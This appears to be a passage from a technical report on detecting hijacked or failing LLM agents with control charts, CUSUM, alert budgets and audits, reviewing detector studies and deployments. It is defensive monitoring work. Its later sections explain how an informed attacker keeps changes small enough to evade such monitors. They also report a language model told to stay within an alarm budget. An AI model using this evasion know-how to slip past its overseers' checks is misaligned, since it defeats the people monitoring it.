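| Ordinary sessions flagged | False alerts per day | Hijacks flagged, out of 40 | Precision | Average days for CUSUM to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 998 | 32 | 3% | 11 |
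| 1% | 200 | 23 | 10% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 11 | 35% | 3 |

The strictest threshold misses most of the hijacks, but it removes a much larger share of the false alerts than of the true ones. The chart improves for the same reason that counting scores in the tail worked better than averaging all scores in the earlier comparison.

The strictest threshold also produces few enough alerts to read them all, about 21 a day. With only four hijacks a day, it has a 72% chance of flagging at least one on the first day. A reviewer could find that hijack the same day, provided the trace reveals it, whereas the chart would take months. Counting alerts is more useful when there are too many to read or when a reviewer cannot recognise a hijacked session from its trace.

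Real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the operator should set the threshold from the scores of real ordinary sessions. A threshold that flags 0.1% of sessions requires a large sample, because only about five sessions in 5,000 would score above it. A week of the hypothetical pipeline's traffic would have about 140.

Some detectors can't offer a strict threshold. If a judge model rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives 0.5% of ordinary sessions a 10, the operator must either accept at least 100 false alerts a day or get no alerts at all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out this limit for any detector with few possible scores. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs, and 25 of its 48 experiments never produced an alert because too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level.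 An operator in this position could review a random sample of the top-scoring sessions or use a second detector to rank them.

### False alarms across many charts

False alarms also add up across charts, as they did for the twenty pairs of CUSUMs. If 40 independent charts each give a false alarm every 370 days on average, there will be a false alarm about every ten days.

The Bonferroni correction makes each chart's false alarms 40 times rarer, so that all 40 charts together produce one a year. On a Shewhart chart, this means moving the limits from three standard deviations to about four, which raises the average time to detect a shift of two standard deviations from 6 days to 42. CUSUM slows down much less. Its threshold $h$ rises from about 4.8 to 8.4, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 17 days instead of 10.

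The operator doesn't have to divide the false-alarm budget equally. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a rule that assigns each possible change a weight and sets lower thresholds for changes with more weight. If the operator gave half the budget to a chart of unusual payments, that chart would detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about 11 days instead of 17, while the other 39 charts would take between 18 and 19. The small extra delay on the other charts is worth accepting if a compromised payment would do far more harm than anything else.

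Another option is to control the share of reported charts that are false alarms. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method ranks the charts by strength of evidence. It requires as much evidence as Bonferroni to report a single chart, but if ten charts each have at least a tenth of that evidence, it reports all ten. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) applies the method to e-detectors, the betting-based rules described earlier.

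The simulations ran 100 data streams for 400 steps. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation.

| Rule | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Steps to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
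| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3% | 85 | 77 |

Benjamini–Hochberg would work well for detecting a swapped model, which is likely to shift many charts at once, but it would offer little advantage if a hijacked tool changed only one chart.

Its guarantee needs care when the operator acts on the first alarm. If nothing has changed, every report is false, so the false share at the first alarm is 100%, however late it comes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore limit the error in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts. In the simulation, they set the thresholds to keep the expected false share below 5% for a report at any of the 400 steps.

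### Combined statistics and tiered alarms

An operator who only needs to know that something has changed can combine the charts. *Sum-CUSUM* adds up the CUSUM values from all of them and compares the total with one threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested it on 50 streams with shifts of 0.4 standard deviations, setting every method to give a false alarm about once in 1,000 steps. Sum-CUSUM detected a change in 25 streams after 8 steps, compared with 27 for separate CUSUMs, and a change in five streams after 37 steps, compared with 44. It does not identify which streams changed.

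The best way to combine charts depends on how many of the monitored streams have changed. In simulations of 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods that discount weak evidence were fastest when one stream changed, while a method that pools small shifts did better when most streams changed. An operator could run one of each but would have to split the allowed false-alarm rate between them.

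Tiered alarms avoid some of this delay. Crossing a low threshold triggers an automatic check, and the system calls a person only if the check also finds something wrong. Suppose the 40 CUSUMs keep their original thresholds, so a false warning comes about every ten days, and the check dismisses nine in ten of those. A person then gets a false alarm about every three months, and a one-standard-deviation shift still triggers a warning in ten days. If higher thresholds alone were used to reach the same false-alarm rate, detecting that shift would take about 14 days. However, the check will sometimes dismiss a real compromise.

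Tiers can also filter alerts about single sessions. If a second detector with the same error rates rechecked the invented pipeline's 1,030 daily alerts, it would keep about 26 true ones and 50 false ones, raising precision from 3% to 34%. This assumes the two detectors' errors are unrelated. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the two models running AlignmentCheck agreed on which sessions to flag much more often than by chance, so a second judge with the same prompt may repeat many of the first one's errors. Comparing sessions with bank or mail records would probably be a more independent check.

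### Starting from the number of investigations

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that in practice the number of cases people can review determines the false-positive rate, although people often choose a threshold based on the precision or detection rate they want. It cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that allowed human review of only 2% of an agent's runs, which would be 400 a day on the invented pipeline. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that its security pipeline, which ends with Google's Gemini model, kept 61% of simulated attacks while producing 5.8 false positives a day.

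An operator can work from capacity to thresholds as follows:

1. **Count the available time.** Suppose the team can read 30 flagged sessions a day and carry out two full investigations of chart alarms a month. Harmless changes will use some of that time, so the operator plans for 20 false session alerts a day and one false chart alarm a month.

2. **Convert the session budget into a rate.** Twenty alerts from 20,000 sessions is a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The conversion depends on how often the detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of an industrial monitor that decides every 30 seconds, where 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. If an agent detector judges every step and sessions average ten steps, 0.1% means 200 a day.

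3. **Choose the threshold within that budget.** The operator scores recent sessions believed to be clean and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than 0.1% of them. If several detectors can send a session for review, the budget applies to all of them together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors with false-positive rates of 10% each would send 47% of cases to review.

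4. **Divide the chart budget.** One false alarm a month across 40 charts allows each chart one every 1,200 days. For CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, that requires an $h$ of about 5.9, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 12 days to detect. The charts that guard against the worst harm can have a larger share of the budget.

5. **Work out what the thresholds would miss.** At 40 hijacks a day, the strict session threshold flags about 11. At four a day, it flags about one, and on 28% of days it flags none. If that is unacceptable, the operator needs a better detector, more reviewers or tighter limits on what the agent can do. Lowering the threshold would only produce alerts that nobody has time to read.

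6. **Replay past data and keep checking.** The operator runs all the rules together on clean history that played no part in setting them and counts the alarms. If there are twice as many as planned, the sessions or charts probably vary more than the calculation assumed. The team then records the outcome of every investigation and repeats the calibration after each change to the tools or tasks.

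## How such monitors have performed on agents

No published test appears to have compromised a working agent pipeline and measured how long a control chart took to detect the compromise. Apart from the simulated groups of agents described earlier, the closest tests use agents that fail for other reasons, such as getting stuck in a loop. The monitors did well when a failure lasted many steps, affected something they recorded, and happened in the same setup that supplied the baseline.

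Dubey ran the largest of these tests, with 2,823 sessions from three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected most of the failures, and none was an attack. Dubey is the study's only author and built both the monitor and most of the test data, so the results would be more convincing if another group reproduced them.

### How Dubey's monitor works

After each step, the software records 43 numbers in three channels. The first channel has 32 numbers that summarise the wording of the step's output, and the second has four that describe token uncertainty. The third records which tool the agent used, how long the step took, how much text it produced and whether it returned an error. For each channel, small neural networks learn from healthy sessions to predict the next step's numbers. Most of their connections are random and fixed, so training takes only 1.7 seconds.

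When the next step arrives, the monitor takes each network's prediction errors in a channel, divides each by its usual size, squares it and keeps the largest. The average of these values across the channel's networks is the channel's surprise at that step. The monitor standardises the surprise against healthy sessions and adds it to an ordinary CUSUM for that channel. It raises an alarm when any of the three sums exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

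Dubey sets $\theta$ by running the monitor on healthy sessions held out from training and recording the highest value each one reaches. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, $\theta$ is the value that only 5% of these sessions exceed. The sums restart at zero in every session, so the budget limits the share of healthy sessions with a false alarm rather than setting an average run length.

### Results by type of failure

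The table shows how often the monitor detected each injected failure. The ranges are wide because detection varied greatly between the nine datasets. Not every dataset included every failure.

| Failure | Share detected, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that lead to more errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
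| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The faults in the last two rows most resemble a hijacked tool or a poisoned document, because they change what the agent reads and may leave its behaviour looking normal. Invented figures were also hard to detect because they left the chart flat. The monitor caught only one of three that arose without an injected fault.

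Dubey then added signals based on the content of tool results, such as how closely a result matches the query that produced it. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and of behavioural failures from 74% to 79%. The new signals did not help when the corruption left the result's text unchanged, and no version of the monitor could detect a wrong but plausible number.

Every monitor based on prediction errors also missed slow changes in the agent's goal. If the agent drifts from its task a little at a time, each step is still easy to predict from the one before. A moving baseline has the same weakness.

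The pattern was similar on ATBench, a set of sessions that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor detected 51% of the sessions in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. This suggests that such a monitor would be more likely to notice a hijacked agent deleting files than one recommending the wrong supplier.

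### Failures that end quickly

CUSUM needs several observations to accumulate evidence, and many sessions are too short to provide them. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that has no long memory and measures how unusual each step is. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher when a session continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, but only nine points higher when it continued for three steps or fewer.

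The effect was much stronger on AFTraj-2K, another set of sessions from outside the study. The monitor ranked these sessions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging 5% of sessions at random. Of the failing sessions, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's start. The monitor detected 51% of the failures with at least nine steps remaining, but only 53 of the 771 failures had that many.

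Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, found a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. The monitor checked a model's answer token by token to detect when it first departed from its source documents. The test used 2,700 answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A neural network estimated how likely each token was to be unsupported, and a CUSUM added up the evidence.

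With thresholds set to give one false alarm per 100 tokens on average, the two versions of this detector caught 24% and 30% of the onsets. When they caught one, the average delay was 11 to 13 tokens. The marked passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm came as the passage was ending. Counting each missed onset as a delay lasting until the end of the answer raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

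The features that Itkin measured differ by about 3.5 units of evidence per token between supported and unsupported text. The standard delay formula from the section on CUSUM therefore gives a shortest possible delay of about $\log(100)/3.5$, or 1.3 tokens. The network's score captured only 0.78 units per token, which gives a predicted delay of 5.9 tokens. The observed delay was about twice that prediction. The formula assumes independent scores, but these were strongly correlated from one token to the next.

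Itkin also measured how much each improvement to a simple detector shortened the detection delay. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31 tokens to detect an onset. A better classifier that also judged each token separately took 18, and adding a CUSUM to accumulate its scores across tokens reduced this to about 13. An operator with limited time should therefore probably improve the classifier before refining how its scores are accumulated.

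### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and then used it on Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. On Llama, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy sessions. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama sessions raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable and that the Qwen baseline was wrong for Llama.

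This sensitivity could help an operator detect a swapped model. If the share of sessions with an alarm jumps to 75% and nobody on the team has changed anything, the operator has good reason to test the model with probes. But after a planned model change, the monitor is useless until the operator recalibrates it.

A change in the users can also make a monitor less accurate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector that measures how far a session's text is from the text of successful sessions. The agents served customers simulated by another language model. When the researchers replaced that model, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, although the agent had not changed. An operator who tests a text-based monitor on simulated users should therefore repeat the test on real ones.

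### Failures that nobody injected

Injected faults may be easier to detect than real ones because they start abruptly and have a known form. Dubey also collected 30 sessions without injected faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven of the failures, the agent stopped without finishing. The monitor, with its original calibration, ranked the failing sessions no higher than the healthy ones. Dubey had raised the model's temperature to 0.9 for these sessions, and even with a baseline collected at that temperature, the monitor gave false alarms in 36% of healthy sessions. A five-line program that checked whether the agent had produced a final answer caught all seven unfinished sessions.

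Naagarajan and Streif studied only failures that arose naturally. In their main test, an agent attempted 660 airline and retail tasks and completed 64. They calibrated each detector on successful sessions alone.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's internal activations from normal | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from normal | 0.551 |
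| Verdict of an LLM judge | 0.433 |

A simple step count worked better than every other signal except the model's internal activations, which an operator can read only by hosting the model. Failing airline sessions were longer than successful ones, while failing retail sessions were slightly shorter, so an operator would have to learn for each type of task whether longer or shorter sessions suggest failure.

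The detector did worse on more silent failures. When the researchers excluded sessions with tool errors, the AUROC for internal activations fell to 0.624, only modestly better than chance. Precision was also low for rare failures, as it was for the hijack detectors discussed earlier. With thresholds that flag 10% of successful sessions, 25% of alerts are correct if one session in 20 fails, and 6% are correct if one in 100 fails.

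*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on two datasets with a total of 5,169 sessions. Its detectors reached accuracies of up to 98% when trained on labelled failures and up to 96% with a method that needs fewer labels. However, accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms in one number, so it does not show how many alerts an operator would have to read. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm is also 98% accurate if 2% of sessions fail.

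### Long conversations

The monitors described so far check an agent's steps or tokens for failures. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether drift detectors could detect a model losing accuracy during a conversation. In each 100-turn conversation, the model had to track something that changed, such as the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn.

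The first problem was that there was no period of normal performance to use as a baseline. With the whole conversation in its context, the model's accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions did not get harder. A detector trained on those turns would have included the decline in its baseline.

Şenol therefore ran a second set of conversations in which the program gave the model a correct summary before each question. In these conversations, accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder at a scheduled turn. Şenol tuned CUSUM rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

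The alarm rules partly explain the poor results. They averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so they could not raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some changes came at turn 34. A later version compared each turn directly with the first 30 and detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama, but it also raised an alarm in 3 of 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

All these rules used the correct answers, which an operator normally doesn't have. Measures that didn't need the correct answers did worse. A rule based on contradictions in the model's reasoning signalled in most of the changing conversations, but also in half of the unchanged ones with Llama and a quarter of those with Gemma. In the conversations with full history, GPT-4o-mini's replies to repeated questions became more alike as its accuracy collapsed. A model that has adopted a wrong belief can reason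 from it consistently. Poisoned memory could also produce consistent errors, so a stable consistency score would be little reassurance.

One conversation also contains too little data. Suppose the monitor averages $W$ turns from each of $m$ conversations, and accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop has to be at least

$$\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

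This formula assumes that turns are independent and that the average is checked only once. Şenol also simulated detectors that check repeatedly, which can detect only larger drops. The table assumes that accuracy starts at 80% and that $W$ is 20.

| Conversations combined | Smallest detectable drop, single look | Smallest detectable drop, simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | about 50 points |
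| 6 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 10 points |

The real drops were between 10 and 30 points, so most were too small to detect in one conversation. When Şenol combined six conversations, the CUSUM detected every type of change in both models. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A busy pipeline has plenty of sessions to combine, and the operator could mix in test tasks whose correct answers are known.

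### Checks with a definite right answer

Some checks can detect failures without a baseline. Dubey ran two such checks on the same sessions as the monitor. One, mentioned earlier, recomputes stated totals, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task requires.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in healthy sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
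| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these sessions, which gave them an advantage. On 120 new sessions, with the checks unchanged, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The checks also worked on Llama without adjustment, whereas the monitor had needed recalibration.

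A third check tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy sessions and caught 46% of the sessions in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, almost always within one step.

The evidence for a low false-alarm rate is weaker for the first two checks than for the third. The first two raised no false alarms in 63 sessions, so their true rate could still be about 5%, or 1,000 false alarms a day on the hypothetical pipeline. The third raised none in 1,825 sessions, so its true rate is unlikely to be much above 0.2%, or 40 a day.

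These checks work only where the operator can specify a correct result in advance. A sum of invoices has one, but a summary of a contract or a choice of supplier usually doesn't. The checks also accept a false tool result if it has the right form. And a hijacked agent could make every required call, report the correct total and then send the invoices to a stranger. To catch that, the operator would need a rule against unrequested actions, or a comparison with the mail log.

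The monitor can respond to extra actions, but its false alarms make it hard to use on individual sessions. With a false alarm rate of 17%, it would flag about 3,500 healthy sessions a day on the invented pipeline. The operator could instead chart the daily number of flags, as with the weak session detector earlier. If a fault affected 1% of sessions and sessions were independent, the CUSUM from the earlier examples would detect the rise in flags in about six days.

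### Reports from live deployments

No published field report appears to give detection and false-alarm rates for a control chart or CUSUM on a live agent. The most detailed report, *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes the first ten months at Uber of a system that judges sessions one at a time. The system covers more than 10,000 sessions a day on employees' computers. One language model screens every session and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which can inspect the source code of tools and look up known attacks and company policies.

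Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly tests by Uber's own security teams. Many false alerts came from long sessions with large amounts of code.

The 34% precision isn't directly comparable to the 3% calculated earlier for the hypothetical detector, because most of Uber's true alerts were about exposed passwords and keys, which are fairly common. Other attacks were extremely rare, so the 34% figure is weak evidence of how well the system detects them. Precision also doesn't count missed attacks. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system missed 14 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks.

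The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that the 49% is a share of alerts, while the benchmark's false-alarm rate is a share of harmless tasks, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Uber eventually added a simpler check for exposed credentials because there were too many alerts for people to review, and the credentials had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. The new check looks for text with the pattern or randomness of a key and can block a prompt before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 suspected credentials it flagged, 206 were real. As in Dubey's tests, a fixed rule worked very well for a failure that was easy to define.

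The coding tool Cursor uses alarms that are closer to control charts. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company treats every unknown tool error as a bug and raises an alarm when any tool's rate of such errors passes a fixed threshold. Alarms for expected errors, such as trying to read a file that doesn't exist, use a separate baseline for each combination of tool and model, because models make different mistakes at different rates. This fits Dubey's finding that a baseline from one model can fail on another. Heule and Katz give no figures for missed problems or false alarms.

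Other systems have had little exposure to real users. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for production agents that achieved an AUROC of 0.92 on synthetic prompts. So far, only its developers have used it, apart from a small private deployment.

The Claude Code episode at least provides a real delay for comparison. Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April 2026, 47 days after the first harmful change.

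## What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

Operators usually judge a chart by how quickly it detects a change of some chosen size. That works for accidental faults, whose size doesn't depend on the chart. An attacker who knows about the chart may keep the change small, so the operator also needs to know how much harm a small change could do before anyone notices.

### Where the delay formula breaks down

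The delay formula from the section on CUSUM is $\log(\gamma)/D$, where $\gamma$ is the average run length and $D$ is the evidence that each observation adds. For a shift of one standard deviation, $D$ is 0.5 a day, so a chart with a false alarm every 465 days should detect the shift in $\log(465)/0.5$, or about 12 days. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, $D$ is 0.005, and the formula gives more than 1,200 days. That can't be the real delay, because the chart would probably raise an alarm by chance long before then.

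In the invented pipeline, a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation means going from 200 blocks a day to 198.6. With the settings used earlier ($k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$), CUSUM takes about 350 days on average to raise an alarm after this fall, compared with 465 days when nothing has changed. Alarms become only a third more frequent, so an alarm is almost no evidence that someone has tampered with the filter.

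Error in the baseline makes the change even harder to detect. With 100 days of history, the estimated mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is as large as the change itself. These figures are for a fixed baseline. A baseline that is updated over time could shift by the full amount of the change and hide it.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse what happens when the attacker knows how often the chart gives false alarms. They model the data as continuous noise whose average shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations. For a CUSUM tuned to that shift, with a threshold $h$ in units of evidence, they use two exact formulas:

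$$\text{time to a false alarm} = \frac{2}{\delta^2}\left(e^{h} - h - 1\right), \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2}{\delta^2}\left(e^{-h} + h - 1\right).$$

A chart designed to detect a change of exactly a tenth of a standard deviation, with one false alarm every 465 days, has a threshold $h$ of about 1.6. Even this chart would take 159 days, or about five months, to detect the change.

The formulas also show why small changes are hard to detect. If $h$ is large, $e^h$ dominates the first bracket, and the false-alarm time is far longer than the delay. But if the operator keeps the same false-alarm time while $\delta$ shrinks, $h$ must shrink too. Both brackets then approach $h^2/2$, so the delay becomes nearly as long as the false-alarm time. The delay grows with the logarithm of $\gamma$ for a change of fixed size, but it can grow in proportion to $\gamma$ if the attacker makes the change smaller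 as $\gamma$ grows.

In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove the same for separate observations, such as daily counts, that follow a normal or exponential distribution. They also give a condition that an operator can check using $\gamma D$, the evidence a change would leave during one average interval between false alarms. The delay is about $\log(\gamma D)/D$ when $\gamma D$ is large, and proportional to $\gamma$ when $\gamma D$ stays near or below 1. For the chart above, $\gamma D$ is about 230 for a shift of one standard deviation and 2.3 for a tenth of one.

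The proofs assume the attacker knows a lot, so the results err on the side of caution for the operator. But they cover only a single lasting change, and an attacker could vary the change over time.

### Bounding total harm

A long delay before detection is not necessarily serious. A filter that lets through 1.4 extra sessions a day lets through about 500 in a year, whereas one that stops working altogether lets through 200 on the first day. The operator should therefore try to limit the total harm before detection, which here is the daily harm multiplied by the delay.

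Ramtin and colleagues prove that the largest such total grows with the square root of $\gamma$ if daily harm is proportional to the shift. Their 2025 formulas imply a maximum of about $0.77\sqrt{\gamma}$, in standard deviations times days. For the invented pipeline that is $0.77 \times \sqrt{465} \times 14$, or about 230 sessions. No rule with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee a lower figure, because CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for each size of change.

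Making false alarms rarer therefore lets more sessions through than it seemed to earlier. Suppose the operator wants them to be ten times rarer. For the weakened filter that blocks 180 sessions a day instead of 200, detection takes only about two days longer, so roughly 46 more sessions get through. But the worst case over changes of every size rises from 230 sessions to about 730.

The square-root growth also depends on how harm is related to the shift. In the 2026 paper, the harm per observation is proportional to $D^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the largest total grows as $\gamma^{1-\rho}$. When harm is proportional to the shift, $\rho = 1/2$ and the total grows as the square root of $\gamma$. If a very small shift causes most of the harm, $\rho$ is close to 0 and the total grows almost as fast as $\gamma$.

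### A measure from industrial control

Engineers who protect power grids and water plants face the same problem, because an intruder who falsifies a sensor reading can choose how much to change it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the detection rule and its threshold, stays below that threshold, and adapts if the operator lowers it. This attacker is never detected, so the usual plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate is useless for judging defenses against them.

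One way to compare detectors is to plot the average time between false alarms on the horizontal axis and the most harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time on the vertical axis. Each alarm threshold gives one point on a detector's curve. If one detector's curve is below another's, that detector allows less harm at the same false alarm rate.

Tests of this on a room-sized water-treatment plant began with attacks that were not designed to stay hidden. A CUSUM caught both a falsified acidity sensor and a pump that stayed on after an off command, while a rule that used only the latest reading caught just the sensor.

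They then carried out hidden attacks on the plant's acidity sensor to push the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes. The detector compared each reading with a model's prediction. Reaching pH 5 took the attacker less than three minutes with two of the models and more than five with the most detailed one. No model could prevent the damage indefinitely, but the most detailed one gave staff more time to find the problem another way.

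In another test, the attacker reported a water tank's level as lower than it was, and the tank would overflow if the gap reached 0.3 metres. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the single-reading rule prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM prevented overflows while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes, which is still eight or nine a day. That rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

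Rules with memory also limited harm better in recorded traffic from a large US water facility and in a simulated power grid, except at grid thresholds so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Memory helps because a single-reading rule allows the same deviation at every step, whereas CUSUM adds the deviations together. Once the total is at the threshold, the largest deviation an attacker can sustain without an alarm is the small allowance that CUSUM subtracts at each step. With the settings used for the invented pipeline, that allowance is half a standard deviation, compared with three for the Shewhart chart.

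### Drawing the plot for an agent pipeline

Some harm to an agent pipeline also accumulates gradually. A weakened filter lets through a few more forbidden requests each day, and an edited system prompt can send a few more orders to one supplier. The operator can plot a count like these on the vertical axis, measure false alarms on real traffic, and measure harm by making changes of many sizes to a test copy of the pipeline. Urbina and colleagues recommend a similar split, because real data gives the most reliable estimates of the time between false alarms, but researchers can rarely attack the systems that produce it.

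One adjustment is necessary. Someone who weakens a filter controls the average number of blocks but not the exact count each day, so any lasting change will eventually trigger an alarm. The operator can therefore plot the average harm up to the alarm, using whichever size of change makes it largest. The run-length calculations from the section on CUSUM give these points for the invented pipeline:

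| Rule | Days between false alarms | Worst-case sessions let through before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | 370 | about 1,120 |
| CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ | 465 | about 550 |
| CUSUM with $k = 0.25$, $h = 8.4$ | 455 | about 400 |

The CUSUM with the smaller $k$ takes almost eight days to detect the fall to 180 blocks, compared with six for the standard one. It still has a lower worst case because it detects very small changes better. An operator more worried about a patient attacker than sudden faults might reasonably choose it.

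All three worst cases are proportional to the daily standard deviation. If retries or changes in the task mix double it from 14 to 28, the worst cases double too, even after the operator has adjusted the limits. Removing predictable variation, such as a weekday pattern, therefore reduces both false alarms and the harm an attacker can do.

### Harm done in a single session

An agent can do much of its harm in a single action rather than gradually. Urbina and colleagues contrast industrial attacks with attacks on information systems, where the attacker usually either gets the information or doesn't. An agent that leaks a database key once may have given away the whole database, and one fraudulent payment can empty an account.

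One such session barely changes a daily count. If the agent in the invented pipeline can send \$50,000 in one payment, an attacker can do at least \$50,000 of harm undetected at any reasonable threshold, even if the chart is made more sensitive. Even an immediate alarm may come too late. At Uber, as described earlier, credentials had often left the company before anyone read the alert.

The plot is therefore useful for detecting weakened filters, biased choices and other repeated harm. When a single session can do all the harm, the operator needs a limit that does not depend on detecting a change in the stream.

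### What informed attackers have achieved in tests

There is little direct evidence on how well attackers can avoid monitors of AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that altering a feature the attacker controls cut the share of attacks one detector flagged from 77.1% to 3.3%, but did not check whether the altered attacks would still work. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) simulated a robot team in which a language model told to stay within an alarm budget of 0.25 to 2 caused 10 to 12 excess alarms per episode, regardless of the budget.

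The robot result is only mildly reassuring, because the model, Qwen3-8B, is small and a more capable one might follow the budget more closely. Operators should use defences that still work against an attacker who knows the monitor's design.

### Signals outside the attacker's reach

Signals that an attacker cannot write are safer, but an attacker can also have partial control over a signal. An attacker who puts instructions in a tool's result controls that text directly, but can influence the agent's later actions only through the model.

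*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* recommends changing attacker-controlled features in test data to see how much a detector depends on them. It also provides some evidence for judging actions instead of text. AlignmentCheck, which was given the agent's tool calls but not their results, flagged 21% of failed hijacking attempts when the agent ran on Llama and 6% when it ran on Claude. A text-based detector trained on the same benchmark flagged 31%. AlignmentCheck was apparently responding more to what the agent did and less to the presence of malicious instructions.

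But an attacker can influence some of AlignmentCheck's inputs too. Hiding the tools' names lowered its AUROC with Llama from 0.856 to 0.765. Whoever supplies a tool also chooses its name, so AlignmentCheck may be less reliable against a malicious supplier.

Combining signals can help if the attacker controls only some of them. At the US water facility, Urbina and colleagues modelled two closely correlated signals together and found that an attacker who falsified one could not move it as far without being detected. The second filter suggested earlier could help in the same way if it ran on a separate system under different administrators.

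No combination of checks is enough if the attacker controls everything the monitor can see. Urbina and colleagues point out that someone who controls all of a plant's sensors and actuators can report normal readings while driving it into an unsafe state. An intruder who controls an agent, its logs and its filters is in the same position. At least one important record, such as a mail provider's log, should therefore come from a system that nobody can reach from the pipeline.

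### Random audits

An audit checks individual sessions in detail, so it can catch an attack that never changes any average. If the operator picks sessions at random after they finish, the attacker cannot know which ones to keep clean.

Suppose reviewers on the invented pipeline audit each session with probability $q$ and recognise every hijacked session they read. On average, $(1-q)/q$ hijacked sessions escape before reviewers catch one, which is 99 sessions if $q$ is 1%. This average doesn't depend on how often the attacker hijacks sessions, because every session has the same chance of an audit. But discovery takes about two or three days on average if the attacker hijacks 40 sessions a day, and nearly two years if the attacker hijacks one a week. If reviewers recognise only half of the hijacked sessions they read, the 99 rises to about 199.

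Auditing 1% of sessions would mean reading 200 a day, which is too many for most teams. With 20 audits a day, an average of 999 hijacked sessions would escape before one was audited. Concentrating audits on sessions that could do serious harm is more efficient. If 100 sessions a day send money to a new recipient, auditing 20 at random gives each a 20% chance of selection, and an average of four fraudulent ones escape before one is audited. The remaining sessions still need some chance of an audit, since the operator may have misjudged where harm can occur.

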